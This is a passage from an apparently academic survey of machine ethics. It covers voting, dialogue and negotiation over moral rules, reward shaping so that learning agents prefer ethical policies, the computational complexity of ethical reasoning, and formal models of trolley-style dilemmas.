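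Governatori and colleagues compare theories by assigning each one a value for every agent and a value for the whole group. One way to calculate a theory's value for an agent is to add up what each rule is worth to that agent, counting only rules that contribute to accepted arguments. Because the standard of acceptance is cautious, a theory that contains both the duty to rescue and the duty not to push in the bridge case gets no value from either until it includes a priority between them. Agents therefore have a reason to propose theories that settle conflicts.

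Governatori and colleagues define three standards for the best theory:

- **Total welfare:** no other theory has a higher value for the group.
- **Pareto efficiency:** no other theory is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.
- **Maximin:** no other theory gives the worst-off agent a higher value. This standard is associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

This example, which is not theirs, shows how much these standards can differ. Three tenants are choosing a rule for the security system in their building. Ana and Ben worry about crime, and Chloe worries about surveillance.

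| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every offence to the police | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Tell the tenant concerned first | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Report nothing | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 2 |

Reporting every offence gives the highest total welfare and would also win a majority vote. Telling the tenant first, which protects Chloe, is the best rule under maximin. All three rules are Pareto efficient, because moving from any one to another makes someone worse off. If the agents replace a rule only when the change harms nobody, they will keep whichever of these rules they start with.

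Adding up the tenants' numbers raises the same problem of scale as adding up the scores of different moral theories. If Chloe multiplies all of hers by 10, the totals become 28, 51 and 75, and reporting nothing wins. Under maximin the same exaggeration hurts her, because she no longer looks badly off. The lowest values become 9, 5 and 2, and the system reports every offence. She can get her way under maximin by dividing her numbers by 10 instead, which makes her the worst-off tenant under every rule, so the system reports nothing. Rescaling her numbers doesn't change which options are Pareto efficient, but in the tenants' case Pareto efficiency doesn't exclude anything.

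Requiring impartiality still leaves the designer to choose between protecting the worst-off and maximising the total. Rawls argued that people would choose maximin if they were made impartial by not knowing which position in society they would occupy. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society should maximise the average. For someone equally likely to be any of the three tenants, that means reporting every offence, which averages about 6.3, compared with 5 and 4 for the alternatives.

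Governatori and colleagues describe the rules resulting from a dialogue as "taken to be morally justified". They deliberately adopt the view that agents make moral rules together rather than discover them as truths. On that view, a fair procedure may be enough to justify its result. This will not persuade a critic who thinks that rules can be wrong even when everyone accepts them. Even if a fair procedure is enough, a dialogue can select only from the theories that somebody has proposed.

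### Negotiation while the system is running

Unlike the tenants in this example, two strangers trying to park in the same space don't have time to discuss rules. Memon, Scoccia and colleagues suggest in *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (2023) that autonomous systems could negotiate on behalf of users with different ethical preferences. Each system acts for one person, and no central program combines everyone's norms.

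Negotiation requires participants to share less information than a fully informed judgement or a dialogue that compares everyone's scores. A system can accept or reject an offer without revealing its user's whole ethical profile, which matters if the profile includes sensitive details such as the user's religion. Negotiation also protects a lone dissenter more than voting does, because each party can refuse an offer.

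The value of this protection depends on what happens if the negotiation fails. Suppose the three tenants leave the decision to their home assistants, and each assistant accepts only an offer that is at least as good for its user as no deal. If no deal means that the system reports nothing, Chloe's assistant rejects both alternatives. If it means that the system reports every offence, Ana's and Ben's assistants reject both alternatives, and Chloe's right to refuse does not help her. A compromise is possible if failure is bad for everybody. If no deal has a value of 2 for each tenant, telling the tenant concerned first is the only rule that makes all three better off.

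When several agreements would improve on no deal, the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the parties' gains under each agreement and choosing the one with the largest product. This avoids the problem with Chloe's scale, because multiplying all of her values by 10, including her value for no deal, multiplies every product by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. The fallback still affects the result, since gains are measured from it. A party with little to lose from failure can hold out for better terms, whether or not its ethical position is better.

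Unanimous agreement is some evidence that a decision is fair to the people negotiating, provided none of them was desperate for a deal, but it is no evidence that the decision is fair to anyone else. A visitor to the building may also appear on its cameras but has no assistant to object on their behalf, so the tenants could all accept a rule that treats visitors badly.

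## Can the environment be changed so that agents avoid the conflict?

Parties that use voting, dialogue or negotiation leave the situation unchanged and look for a decision they can accept. A designer who controls what agents gain from their actions can instead try to make the right action the most rewarding one. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) develops this idea for agents that learn from rewards.

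### A game about litter

In the public civility game, two agents walk to their destinations every day, and garbage blocks the way of one of them. That agent can push the garbage aside at once, wait until the other agent has gone before pushing it, or take it to a bin. Pushing it at once is quickest but may hit the other agent. The table compares the quickest policy with using the bin. Each cell gives the left agent's expected reward and then the right agent's, counting only speed and injuries.

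| | Right uses the bin | Right pushes it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Left uses the bin** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| **Left pushes it away** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

An agent's payoff is 1.08 higher if it pushes the garbage away, whatever the other agent does. Both agents pushing it away is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its policy alone.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues model such situations as Markov games, which extend the Markov decision process to several agents with their own rewards. They call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much reward as possible for praiseworthy actions. Here the norm forbids throwing garbage at the other agent, and using the bin is praiseworthy. They call a Markov game a sequential moral dilemma if at least one Nash equilibrium has an agent behaving unethically and at least one joint policy has all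 agents behaving ethically.

The second condition means that this is not a moral dilemma in the strict sense, because every agent has an option that violates nothing. The only obstacle is that taking this option lowers the agent's own reward. The situation is closer to a social dilemma, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues present it as a model of one. Even that comparison is inexact, because mutual restraint slightly lowers both agents' rewards (5.30 when both use the bin, against 5.45). The benefit is a clean street, which their own rewards do not include.

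### Penalties and bonuses

A structural solution to a social dilemma changes the rules of the game, so it does not depend on the agents being unselfish. Here the designer adds a penalty for breaking the norm and a bonus for using the bin. To be safe, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require that an ethical agent's worst case beat an unethical agent's best case. Before the change, the ethical agent's worst case is 4.37 and the unethical agent's best case is 6.38. They set both the penalty and the bonus at 10, though many other values would work.

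They then let the agents learn in three versions of the game:

| Version | Steps to destination | Episodes with an injury | Garbage ends up in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Penalty only | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Penalty and bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty stops the violence but gives agents no reason to prefer the bin to the side of the street, so the garbage ends up in each place equally often. Adding the bonus gets all the garbage into the bin and takes hardly any extra time.

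### Finding the weight

Choosing 10 by hand is easy in a small game but gives no general method. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, calculate the incentive instead. They treat ethical value as a second objective and combine it with the agent's own objective in a single reward, a step they call ethical embedding:

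R = R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E).

R₀ is the agent's individual reward, R_N is the penalty for violating norms (zero or negative), and R_E is the bonus for praiseworthy actions (zero or positive). The ethical weight w is the same for every agent. The aim is to find the lowest w that makes ethical behaviour each agent's best policy.

Suppose the garbage is in front of the left agent, which can either take it to the bin or wait and push it aside harmlessly. In this version of the game, using the bin has an individual value of −0.59 and an ethical value of 2.4. Pushing the garbage aside has an individual value of 0.59 and an ethical value of 0. The two options are equally good when

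−0.59 + 2.4w = 0.59,

which gives w = 1.18 / 2.4, or about 0.49. With any higher weight, the agent prefers the bin.

The right agent starts one cell nearer its destination and loses more by using the bin. Its individual values are 0.59 for using the bin and 2.27 for pushing the garbage aside, so it needs a weight of 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. Both agents share one weight, which must be high enough for each of them, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take the larger figure and add a small margin, which gives 0.71. Using the bin is then worth about 2.29 to the right agent, just above the 2.27 for pushing the garbage aside. In their test, both agents learned to use the bin, which reduced their individual rewards by about 6%.

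The calculation can ignore the violent option because the best policy becomes more ethical as the weight rises from zero. The last policy that the most ethical one has to outscore is therefore the second most ethical.

Hal's designer had no basis for choosing the size of a penalty for theft. Here, the designer has already decided that ethics comes first, so the weight only has to be high enough. The figure of 0.71 is more like the threshold at which the more reluctant agent complies, not an estimate of what a clean street is worth.

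A separate question is whether an agent that uses the bin for the bonus is behaving morally. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) look for clearer criteria in philosophical work about norms.

### When a sufficient weight exists

For a single agent, some weight on ethics is always high enough if the problem is finite and an ethical policy exists. In that case, only finitely many deterministic policies need to be considered. Each unethical one falls short of the best ethical value by a definite amount, and a large enough weight makes that shortfall outweigh anything the policy gains elsewhere. The weighted sum therefore has the same effect as a lexicographic order with ethics first.

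Weighted sums can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three policies have individual and ethical values of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and w is the weight on ethical value. The middle policy beats the first only if w is above 1.5, and beats the last only if w is below about 0.67, so no weight selects it. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar acknowledge this limitation in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023). It does not affect their method, which aims for the highest possible ethical value rather than a compromise.

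With several agents, the guarantee needs stronger assumptions. Each agent must have a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and that also serves its own goals best among the ethical policies. The method for calculating the weight also assumes that an agent needs the largest weight when everyone else already behaves ethically. This is plausible when a few agents can do all that ethics requires, as when one passer-by can rescue a child from a pond. It is less plausible for fishers, who may lose more by limiting their catch alone than by doing so together. A weight calculated for fishers who all limit their catch could then be too low to persuade one to do so alone.

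If these assumptions hold, a weight slightly above the minimum makes every Nash equilibrium of the new game ethical. An agent that learns to do the best it can for itself, given what the others do, will then behave ethically.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues change the rewards instead of building agents that put ethics first, because the agents may come from other developers, who choose their own learning algorithms and priorities. This is a good reason, but the method works only if the agents respond to the added reward. In a simulation, the designer can set that reward directly, while agents that belong to other firms would need an incentive they respond to, such as a payment or a fine.

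### Replacing exact calculation with learning

The exact method is practical only for small problems. For each agent, it has to find which policies are best at different weights, and this step takes up most of the computation. The learning algorithms with the necessary guarantees also scale badly. Q-learning, for example, keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. The 2023 study used two agents on a 3-by-4 grid.

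In 2025, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, applied the idea to a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many to list. They replace both main calculations with the training of neural networks:

1. **The reference policy.** The agents train with a lexicographic algorithm that puts the ethical reward first and their own reward second. The result sets the standard of ethical behaviour for the next step.
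2. **The weight.** The designer chooses a range that should contain the answer. The agents train with the combined reward, using the weight in the middle of the range. If their total ethical reward is close enough to the reference, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. It stops when the range is narrow enough.

### The gathering game

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested this in a game where five agents collect apples for 500 steps and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient ones in 15%. A shared donation box holds up to 15 apples. Inefficient agents can't survive unless the efficient ones donate.

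An agent's individual reward is +1 for each apple it collects, −1 for each step it spends below the survival threshold, and −1 for each apple it donates. When the agent has enough apples to survive, its ethical reward is +0.7 for donating one and −1 for taking one from the box.

The search began with weights from 0 to 10 and stopped once the range was narrower than 0.2. With two efficient agents, weights of 5 and 2.5 passed the test, while 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375 failed, so the search ended at 2.5. With four efficient agents, it ended at about 1.72. The difference makes sense because two donors supporting three others have to give away more than four donors supporting one. Each version required seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search.

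Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then trained new agents with the chosen weights. These agents learned independently, with a different algorithm from those used to find the weights. The table shows how often all five agents survived.

| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| New agents, combined reward | 100% | 98% |

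This is good evidence that the incentives work in this game, especially because survival is separate from the ethical reward that the agents were trained to collect. It also matters that the weight is not much higher than necessary. In the experiments, weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual rewards and barely improved their ethical ones, although in theory a higher weight should do no harm.

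The totals do not show how unequally the agents fared, however. In the version with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent had an average individual return of −7.93 under the reference policy but −18.10 among the newly trained agents. The efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the inefficient one. The search for a weight does not penalise this, because it adds up the agents' ethical rewards and does not count their individual returns.

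Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, find the weight in a different way. They train the agents once with a weight of 10 and once with a weight of 0, and calculate where the two resulting policies would be equally good for each agent, as in the litter example. For one efficient agent in their version of the gathering game, the equation is

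−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w,

which gives a weight of about 2.5. This was the highest weight that any agent needed, and they rounded it up to 2.6. All the agents then survived in every simulation, whereas with a weight of 0 this never happened.

### The guarantee that is lost

A proof shows that, if the exact method's assumptions hold, agents that reach an equilibrium will behave ethically. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues state that their approximate method has no such guarantee, because neural networks may learn suboptimal policies.

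This can cause errors at every stage. The reference policy may be less ethical than the best one possible, which would set the standard too low. A weight may fail the test because the agents trained badly, even though the incentive was sufficient. A weight may also pass because the agents happened to reach an ethical equilibrium, even though the game still has an unethical one that agents from another developer could learn. The successful test with a different algorithm makes this less worrying for the gathering game but doesn't rule it out.

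### Why no weight helps when every option is wrong

Both methods assume that the agents have an ethical policy to learn. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a trivial counterexample, a game with one state, one action, and a norm that forbids that action. Increasing the weight lowers the agent's reward, but the agent has no other action to take.

Adding options doesn't help if all of them are wrong. Suppose the robot at the bridge incurs a penalty of 10 for pushing the person and also 10 for letting the swimmer drown. If the penalties are weighted by w, each option loses 10w, so the robot's choice depends only on its individual reward, whatever the weight is. If a rescue would delay its task, the robot lets the swimmer drown.

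If the designer reduces the penalty for pushing to 6, a large enough weight now makes the robot push past and rescue the swimmer. This happens only because the designer has already judged pushing to be the lesser wrong, and the weight can strengthen that judgement but not replace it.

The method also fails if the designer treats the rescue as praiseworthy rather than obligatory. The later papers define an ethical policy as one that does best on both penalties and bonuses. Holding back avoids the penalty for pushing, while the rescue earns the bonus, so neither policy is best on both. The robot therefore has no ethical policy, so the proof that a sufficient weight exists does not apply.

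A designer could try to avoid this by treating the two duties as separate values and ranking them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* extends ethical embedding to several values for a single agent. Its example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). The vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks these values, so in the bridge case the designer would also have to decide which duty comes first before calculating any weights.

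## How hard is it to compute an answer?

Once a designer has ranked the duties, the robot still has to work out what the ranking requires before the swimmer drowns. The time this takes depends partly on the hardware and partly on the problem. Complexity theory covers the second part, describing how the number of steps grows with the problem's size. Theorists usually analyze the worst case, the hardest input of each size, because a guarantee has to hold for every input.

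### Polynomial time, NP and the second level

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² for n norms. With n² steps, doubling the number of norms multiplies the steps by about four. With exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, adding a single norm doubles the steps. If an algorithm runs in polynomial time and the power is small, a designer can usually work out how large a problem it can solve before its deadline.

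NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a machine can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is slow. "Is there an option that obeys all these norms?" is typically in NP, because the agent can test any proposed option against the norms one by one. An NP-complete question is as hard as any in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though no one has proved it.

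In the related class coNP, the "no" answers have quick proofs. The question "Does every option break some norm?" is typically in coNP. One compliant option shows that the answer is no, but a yes may require ruling out every option. An agent that reaches its deadline without finding a compliant option therefore doesn't know whether there was one. The person in the train cockpit in the first section is in this position.

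For problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. Suppose the robot must determine whether some maximal set of norms requires a rescue, and it already has a candidate set. It still has to confirm that no other norm can be added without conflict, and that no course of action obeys the whole set without a rescue. Each check may take a long search, so the robot may reach its deadline with the right answer but no confirmation that it is right.

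### Where the possibilities multiply

If the norms form n independent conflicting pairs, each consisting of "do this" and "do not do this" for a different action, then a maximal set keeps exactly one norm from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ maximal sets. Three pairs produce 8 sets, and thirty produce more than a billion. With fifty pairs, a computer that listed a million sets per second would need about 36 years.

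Since these pairs are independent, the agent can deal with each one separately and never list the combinations, so a large number of sets does not by itself make a question hard. It becomes hard when a choice in one pair limits the choices in others. A strict priority order still helps, because the agent then needs only one pass through the 2n norms, but checking whether a norm is consistent with those already kept can be NP-complete.

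Adding agents has a similar effect. If each of m agents has k actions, there are kᵐ joint actions. The two cars on the highway had three actions each, which gave the nine cells in the table. Ten such cars have 59,049 joint actions, and twenty have almost 3.5 billion. Two cars that each make ten decisions in a row also have almost 3.5 billion joint sequences.

Cristani and Burato's claim that ordering actions is practical depends on the number of actions. Comparing every pair in a list of n actions takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for each criterion, which is polynomial in n. But if the list contains every joint plan for a group of agents, n grows exponentially with the number of agents.

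### Results for norms and arguments

In *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, Delgrande (2020) studies conditional obligations that more specific ones can override. In his example, a first-aid agent should give water to anyone who is overheated, but not to someone with reduced consciousness, who might inhale it. He ignores violations of overridden rules and ranks one situation above another if its remaining violations are a proper subset of the other's. The agent then determines what is true in all the best situations compatible with the facts.

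Delgrande proves that answering this question is complete for the second level when the rules use propositional logic, so it is as hard as any question of its type at that level. To show that giving water is not required, the agent must search for a situation in which nobody gives water and show that none of the situations compatible with the facts is better.

Delgrande describes this complexity as manageable and says that most approaches to nonmonotonic reasoning, which allows conclusions to be withdrawn, have the same complexity. One of these is default logic, which Horty used for moral dilemmas. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that its bold and cautious questions are both complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Adding obligations therefore does not increase the complexity, but the computation may still take too long for a robot with a deadline.

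Argumentation ranges from cheap to expensive, depending on the question:

| Question | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Which arguments stand if the attacks form no cycles? | polynomial time |
| Does an argument belong to at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is an argument accepted under every ranking of the values? | coNP-complete |
| Does an argument belong to every preferred extension? | complete for the second level |

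The third row concerns what Bench-Capon calls objective acceptability. With two values, life and property, he had two rankings to check. Fifteen values have about 1.3 trillion strict rankings. The result implies that, unless P equals NP, no method avoids exponential growth in every case.

Logics based on possible worlds can be harder still. Deleting the consistency axiom from standard deontic logic leaves the system K. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that deciding whether a formula of K is always true is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it includes problems well beyond the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

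### Stenseke's analysis of moral theories

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, considers moral theories rather than particular logics. He asks how long an ordinary computer would need to find exact solutions to the problems these theories pose for an agent.

**Consequences.** Stenseke first assumes that an oracle tells the agent how good any outcome would be. Choosing the best of n actions then takes n questions. If the agent can perform several actions, and the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts, it has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If the order also matters, the number grows factorially. With ten actions, there are 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered sequences.

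This result assumes that any combination of actions can have any value. If the values of individual actions added up, the agent could finish after n questions by performing every action with a positive value. Real cases probably fall in between, since most of what a robot does in one room doesn't affect the value of what it does in another.

Without the oracle, the agent has to predict outcomes. Stenseke cites proofs that prediction with Bayesian networks, which represent how events affect each other's probabilities, is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even when the prediction only has to be approximate. If the agent is also unsure what state it is in, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete over a limited period and undecidable over an unlimited one, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. When several agents see different things, like the drone and the helicopter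 in the harbour, planning is harder still, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P equals NP.

**Duties.** A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply if the machine has stored the right action for every situation. But it may have to store a huge number of them, since thirty yes-or-no features can describe more than a billion situations. Stenseke also considers the Golden Rule. An agent that tests n actions against p of its own preferences needs about n × p steps. Considering other people's preferences multiplies this by the number of people, which still takes little computation but requires the agent to know what everybody wants.

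Some duties depend on which rules would work well if everyone followed them. Stenseke models these duties with equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, agents follow signals such as traffic lights, and no agent can expect to gain by ignoring its signal. An algorithm can find some correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for many kinds of large game. A moral designer would want the one with the highest total payoff, but finding it is NP-hard in nearly all of these games.

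**Virtues.** Stenseke analyses only one part of virtue, the ability to learn from experience. Suppose an agent learns to recognise courageous acts from labelled examples, and one of the rules it considers is correct. The number of examples that suffices is

(1/ε) × ln(H/δ),

where H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the designer will tolerate, and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. With about a million rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, 370 examples are enough. The formula counts examples rather than computation, however, and finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard.

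### What follows about moral tractability

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This holds if a perfect machine must solve every possible problem of these kinds exactly and in polynomial time, but it doesn't mean that a machine must fail on the problems it actually faces.

Stenseke also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, a hypothesis that moral behaviour and thought are limited by what an agent can compute with reasonable resources. He argues that if a theory is supposed to guide action, its followers should be able to solve the problems it sets. This resembles "ought implies can", applied to computation. He suggests that the thesis could also help judge responsibility by separating agents who acted badly from those who lacked the time, memory or knowledge to do better. That seems sensible, although a designer who deploys a robot with too little computing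 power may still be at fault.

Most of the theorems he uses are established results about problems in planning, games and learning, so his conclusions about ethics depend on how well those problems represent moral theories. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) points to two earlier analyses with conflicting results. *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) puts consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, but Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) found that judging a plan by deontological principles takes linear time, while judging it by utilitarian ones is PSPACE-complete.

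The gap Lindner and colleagues found between deontology and utilitarianism probably arises because a deontologist can check a plan one action at a time, whereas a utilitarian has to know whether a better plan exists. If the deontologist also had to find a plan that broke no rule, much of deontology's computational advantage could disappear. Stenseke says there is no straightforward answer to whether deontology is computationally simpler, and that the common claim that it is simpler is often false.

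### Rare worst cases and simpler languages

Worst-case results do not show how often hard inputs occur. Suppose an agent has 100 norms, where ten form five independent conflicting pairs and the other 90 conflict with nothing. There are only 32 maximal conflict-free sets, and adding more norms that conflict with nothing does not increase that number. Stenseke acknowledges that small inputs cause little trouble and that the running time of many NP-hard problems grows steeply with only one part of the input. That part may stay small for a robot with a narrow job.

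Whether real dilemmas are usually easy inputs is an empirical question that small tests cannot settle. Kolker and colleagues' planner was fast, for example, but they tested it on only one small problem. If a system accepts norms from outside, its designers also have to consider that somebody might submit a set meant to slow it down.

A designer can instead restrict what the norms may express. Stenseke describes a defeasible deontic logic, published by Governatori and colleagues in 2013, in which obligations and permissions can be computed in polynomial time. The logic is this fast because it applies obligation and permission only to simple statements and their negations, so it can't directly express Smith's duty to "fight or serve". A designer could rewrite the duty as "if Smith does not fight, he must serve", but this no longer treats the two options alike, since only serving is stated as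 an obligation. The restriction is a good trade-off if the robot's norms are mostly simple commands with exceptions, but a poor one if many offer alternatives.

### Shortcuts with and without an error bound

The last option is to accept an answer that may not be the best. Some shortcuts have an error bound, a proven limit on how far the answer can be from the best one.

An agent that wants to obey as many norms as possible can always obey at least half of them if each norm demands a single thing ("report", "do not push") or at least one of several ("fight or serve"). The agent can compare any complete course of action with its exact opposite, which does everything the first leaves out and nothing that it includes. The opposite obeys every norm that the first breaks, so whichever obeys more norms obeys at least half. If the norms come in conflicting pairs, no agent can obey more than half.

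This bound holds only if the opposite course is possible, which it may not be. In the bridge case, for example, the opposite of pushing without rescuing is rescuing without pushing, which the agent cannot do. The bound also gives every norm equal weight, so the half that the agent breaks may include the most important ones.

Another shortcut is to go through the norms in any order and keep each one that is compatible with those already kept. This always produces a maximal set, but there is no useful bound on how many norms the agent obeys. If the first norm conflicts with each of 99 others, and those 99 are compatible with one another, the agent obeys one norm when it could have obeyed 99. Gasparini and colleagues' shortcuts for the harbour did well in simulation, but tests in one simulated harbour do not establish a bound on how badly the shortcuts can do.

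An agent with an accurate simulator can estimate a plan's risk by random sampling, which means running the plan many times and counting the violations. About 18,500 independent runs are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however complicated the plan is. This is far too coarse for a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Stenseke mentions a similar limitation in a method for Bayesian networks, which approximates probabilities in polynomial time only if the network contains no extreme ones. A network that models rare disasters would contain such probabilities.

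A search that stops at a deadline can sometimes calculate a bound on how far its best plan is from optimal. If the best plan so far breaks three norms, and the search has shown that every plan breaks at least two, then that plan breaks at most one more than necessary. Kasenberg and colleagues propose that an agent act on the least immoral option it finds in time. Without such a bound, the agent cannot tell how much better the best option might be.

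Even when the error in an approximate answer has a known bound, someone still has to justify accepting that error in each case. Stenseke gives this as a reason for focusing on exact solutions.

Stenseke and Balkenius compared exact and approximate choice in a small experiment. They created ten situations in which each action had a value between −40 and 40. The agent could learn an action's value only by trying it. One algorithm tried every action and then searched for the best one each time. A second repeated any action that it knew to have a positive value. A third tried every action, like the first, but then stored the best one for each situation as a rule.

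The second algorithm was much faster than the first but looked only for a satisfactory action, so it could keep choosing an action worth 1 when another was worth 40. The third matched the first algorithm's results with a twentieth of the computation. Its rules stay optimal only while the same situations recur with the same values, and it had to try even the worst action once to learn those rules. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend such exploration only where no action is devastating.

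The second algorithm also has a problem with dilemmas. If every action in a situation has a negative value, the procedure as printed tries each one once and then does nothing, because no action is untried or has a positive value. A designer would need to add a fallback, such as repeating the least bad action.

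## Who supplies the facts and rankings, and have these methods been shown to work?

Stenseke and Balkenius's agents learned what an action was worth by trying it. The robot at the bridge has only one chance, so someone has to supply the values beforehand. Every formal method needs a list of options, a prediction of what each option leads to, and a ranking of the relevant norms, values or outcomes. Designers usually enter all of this by hand, as they did with the routes for the aircraft without brakes and Hal's risk of dying without insulin. If one of these inputs is wrong, a program can recommend something terrible even if it processes them all correctly.

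### From a story to a formal model

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, show how much a designer has to decide even in a simple case. A trolley is heading for five people. The agent, on a bridge next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley, can push him or do nothing. The model describes the world by two facts, whether the man is alive and whether the five are alive. A program then classifies each decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under three ethical theories.

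The utilitarian test compares the good results of the two decisions and, separately, the bad results. A decision is acceptable only if it does better on both. The designers specify that five people alive is better than one and that one death is better than five, so pushing is acceptable and doing nothing is not.

The deontological test depends only on the decision itself, which the designers label good, neutral or bad. They label pushing bad and doing nothing neutral, which reverses the verdicts. The program adds nothing to these judgments because the test only returns the designers' labels.

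The principle of double effect rejects both decisions. Pushing is bad in itself and uses the man's death as a means, while doing nothing leads to five deaths, which are out of proportion to the one life it saves.

### Adding one fact

Bonnemains and colleagues then add a third fact, whether the agent becomes a murderer, and suppose that avoiding this matters more than saving the five. Doing nothing now has two good results (the man lives and the agent is not a murderer), while pushing still has one. The program therefore needs a rule for comparing groups of results, and the paper offers two:

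- **Each for one:** group A is better than group B if every result in A is better than at least one result in B.
- **One for each:** group A is better than group B if, for every result in B, at least one result in A is better.

Under the first rule, pushing has the better good results, because saving five is better than saving one. Under the second, doing nothing does, because avoiding murder is better than saving five. The paper works out only this half of the comparison. If we rank the bad results in the same way, so that becoming a murderer is worse than five deaths, each rule favours the opposite decision on that side:

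| | Better good results | Better bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra fact | push | push |
| With it, "each for one" | push | do nothing |
| With it, "one for each" | do nothing | push |

A decision has to do better on both counts, so the utilitarian verdict on pushing changes from acceptable to undetermined, whichever rule the designer picks. The people on the track are in the same position as before. A utilitarian would probably object that "becomes a murderer" isn't a relevant kind of consequence, and that counting it adds a rule against killing under another name. That seems right, but the program cannot detect the problem.

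### Blocking a missile

The paper's main example is a military drone sent to destroy an automated launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians.

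| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on the comparison rule |

The utilitarian verdicts also require ranking people above goods, since the test is otherwise undetermined for both decisions. Under this ranking, even the slightest harm to people outweighs any loss of goods, which Bonnemains and colleagues admit can lead to questionable conclusions.

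Double effect forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is modeled as the means of saving the civilians. A designer could just as reasonably say that stopping the missile saves them and that the drone's destruction is a side effect. Blocking the missile satisfies the principle's other two conditions, so changing this causal statement changes the verdict from unacceptable to acceptable. The lights in the burning house raised the same problem.

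Destroying the launcher passes under "each for one" and fails under "one for each". "One for each" requires the harm to civilians to be proportionate to every benefit separately, including the drone's own survival. The decision would pass if protecting the factory were the only benefit, but it fails because the drone also survives and completes its mission. An extra benefit should not make a decision worse, which is a good reason to reject "one for each" as a test of proportionality. A designer who had tried only the trolley case would not have noticed this problem.

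This list of choices is incomplete. The model assumes that the agent already knows it is in a dilemma, knows all its options and is certain of their effects. People also choose and calibrate the robot's sensors, and decide which of the detected facts are relevant. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that formalisation makes it possible to locate subjectivity but does not remove it. This is an advantage over an informal judgement because a critic of the drone's verdict can point to the exact statement they dispute.

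### Asking people when a rule may be broken

Designers could take the disputed inputs from the public instead of relying on their own judgement. In 2020, researchers tried this with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined waiting at a deli, a single-person bathroom or airport security, and judged whether people with various reasons for cutting could go to the front. In one of the 25 scenarios, a person at the deli only wanted a new spoon from the cashier.

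Participants also estimated how each case would affect the person cutting and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone could always cut in line for that reason. Half gave these estimates before their verdicts and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

The share of people who approved of cutting varied gradually from one scenario to the next. If people had followed a strict rule against cutting, they would have rejected every case, and if they had made one exception, for people who don't want the main service, the answers would have split into two clear groups. The estimate about everyone being allowed to cut correlated most strongly with the verdicts, while the benefit to the person cutting appeared to have little influence.

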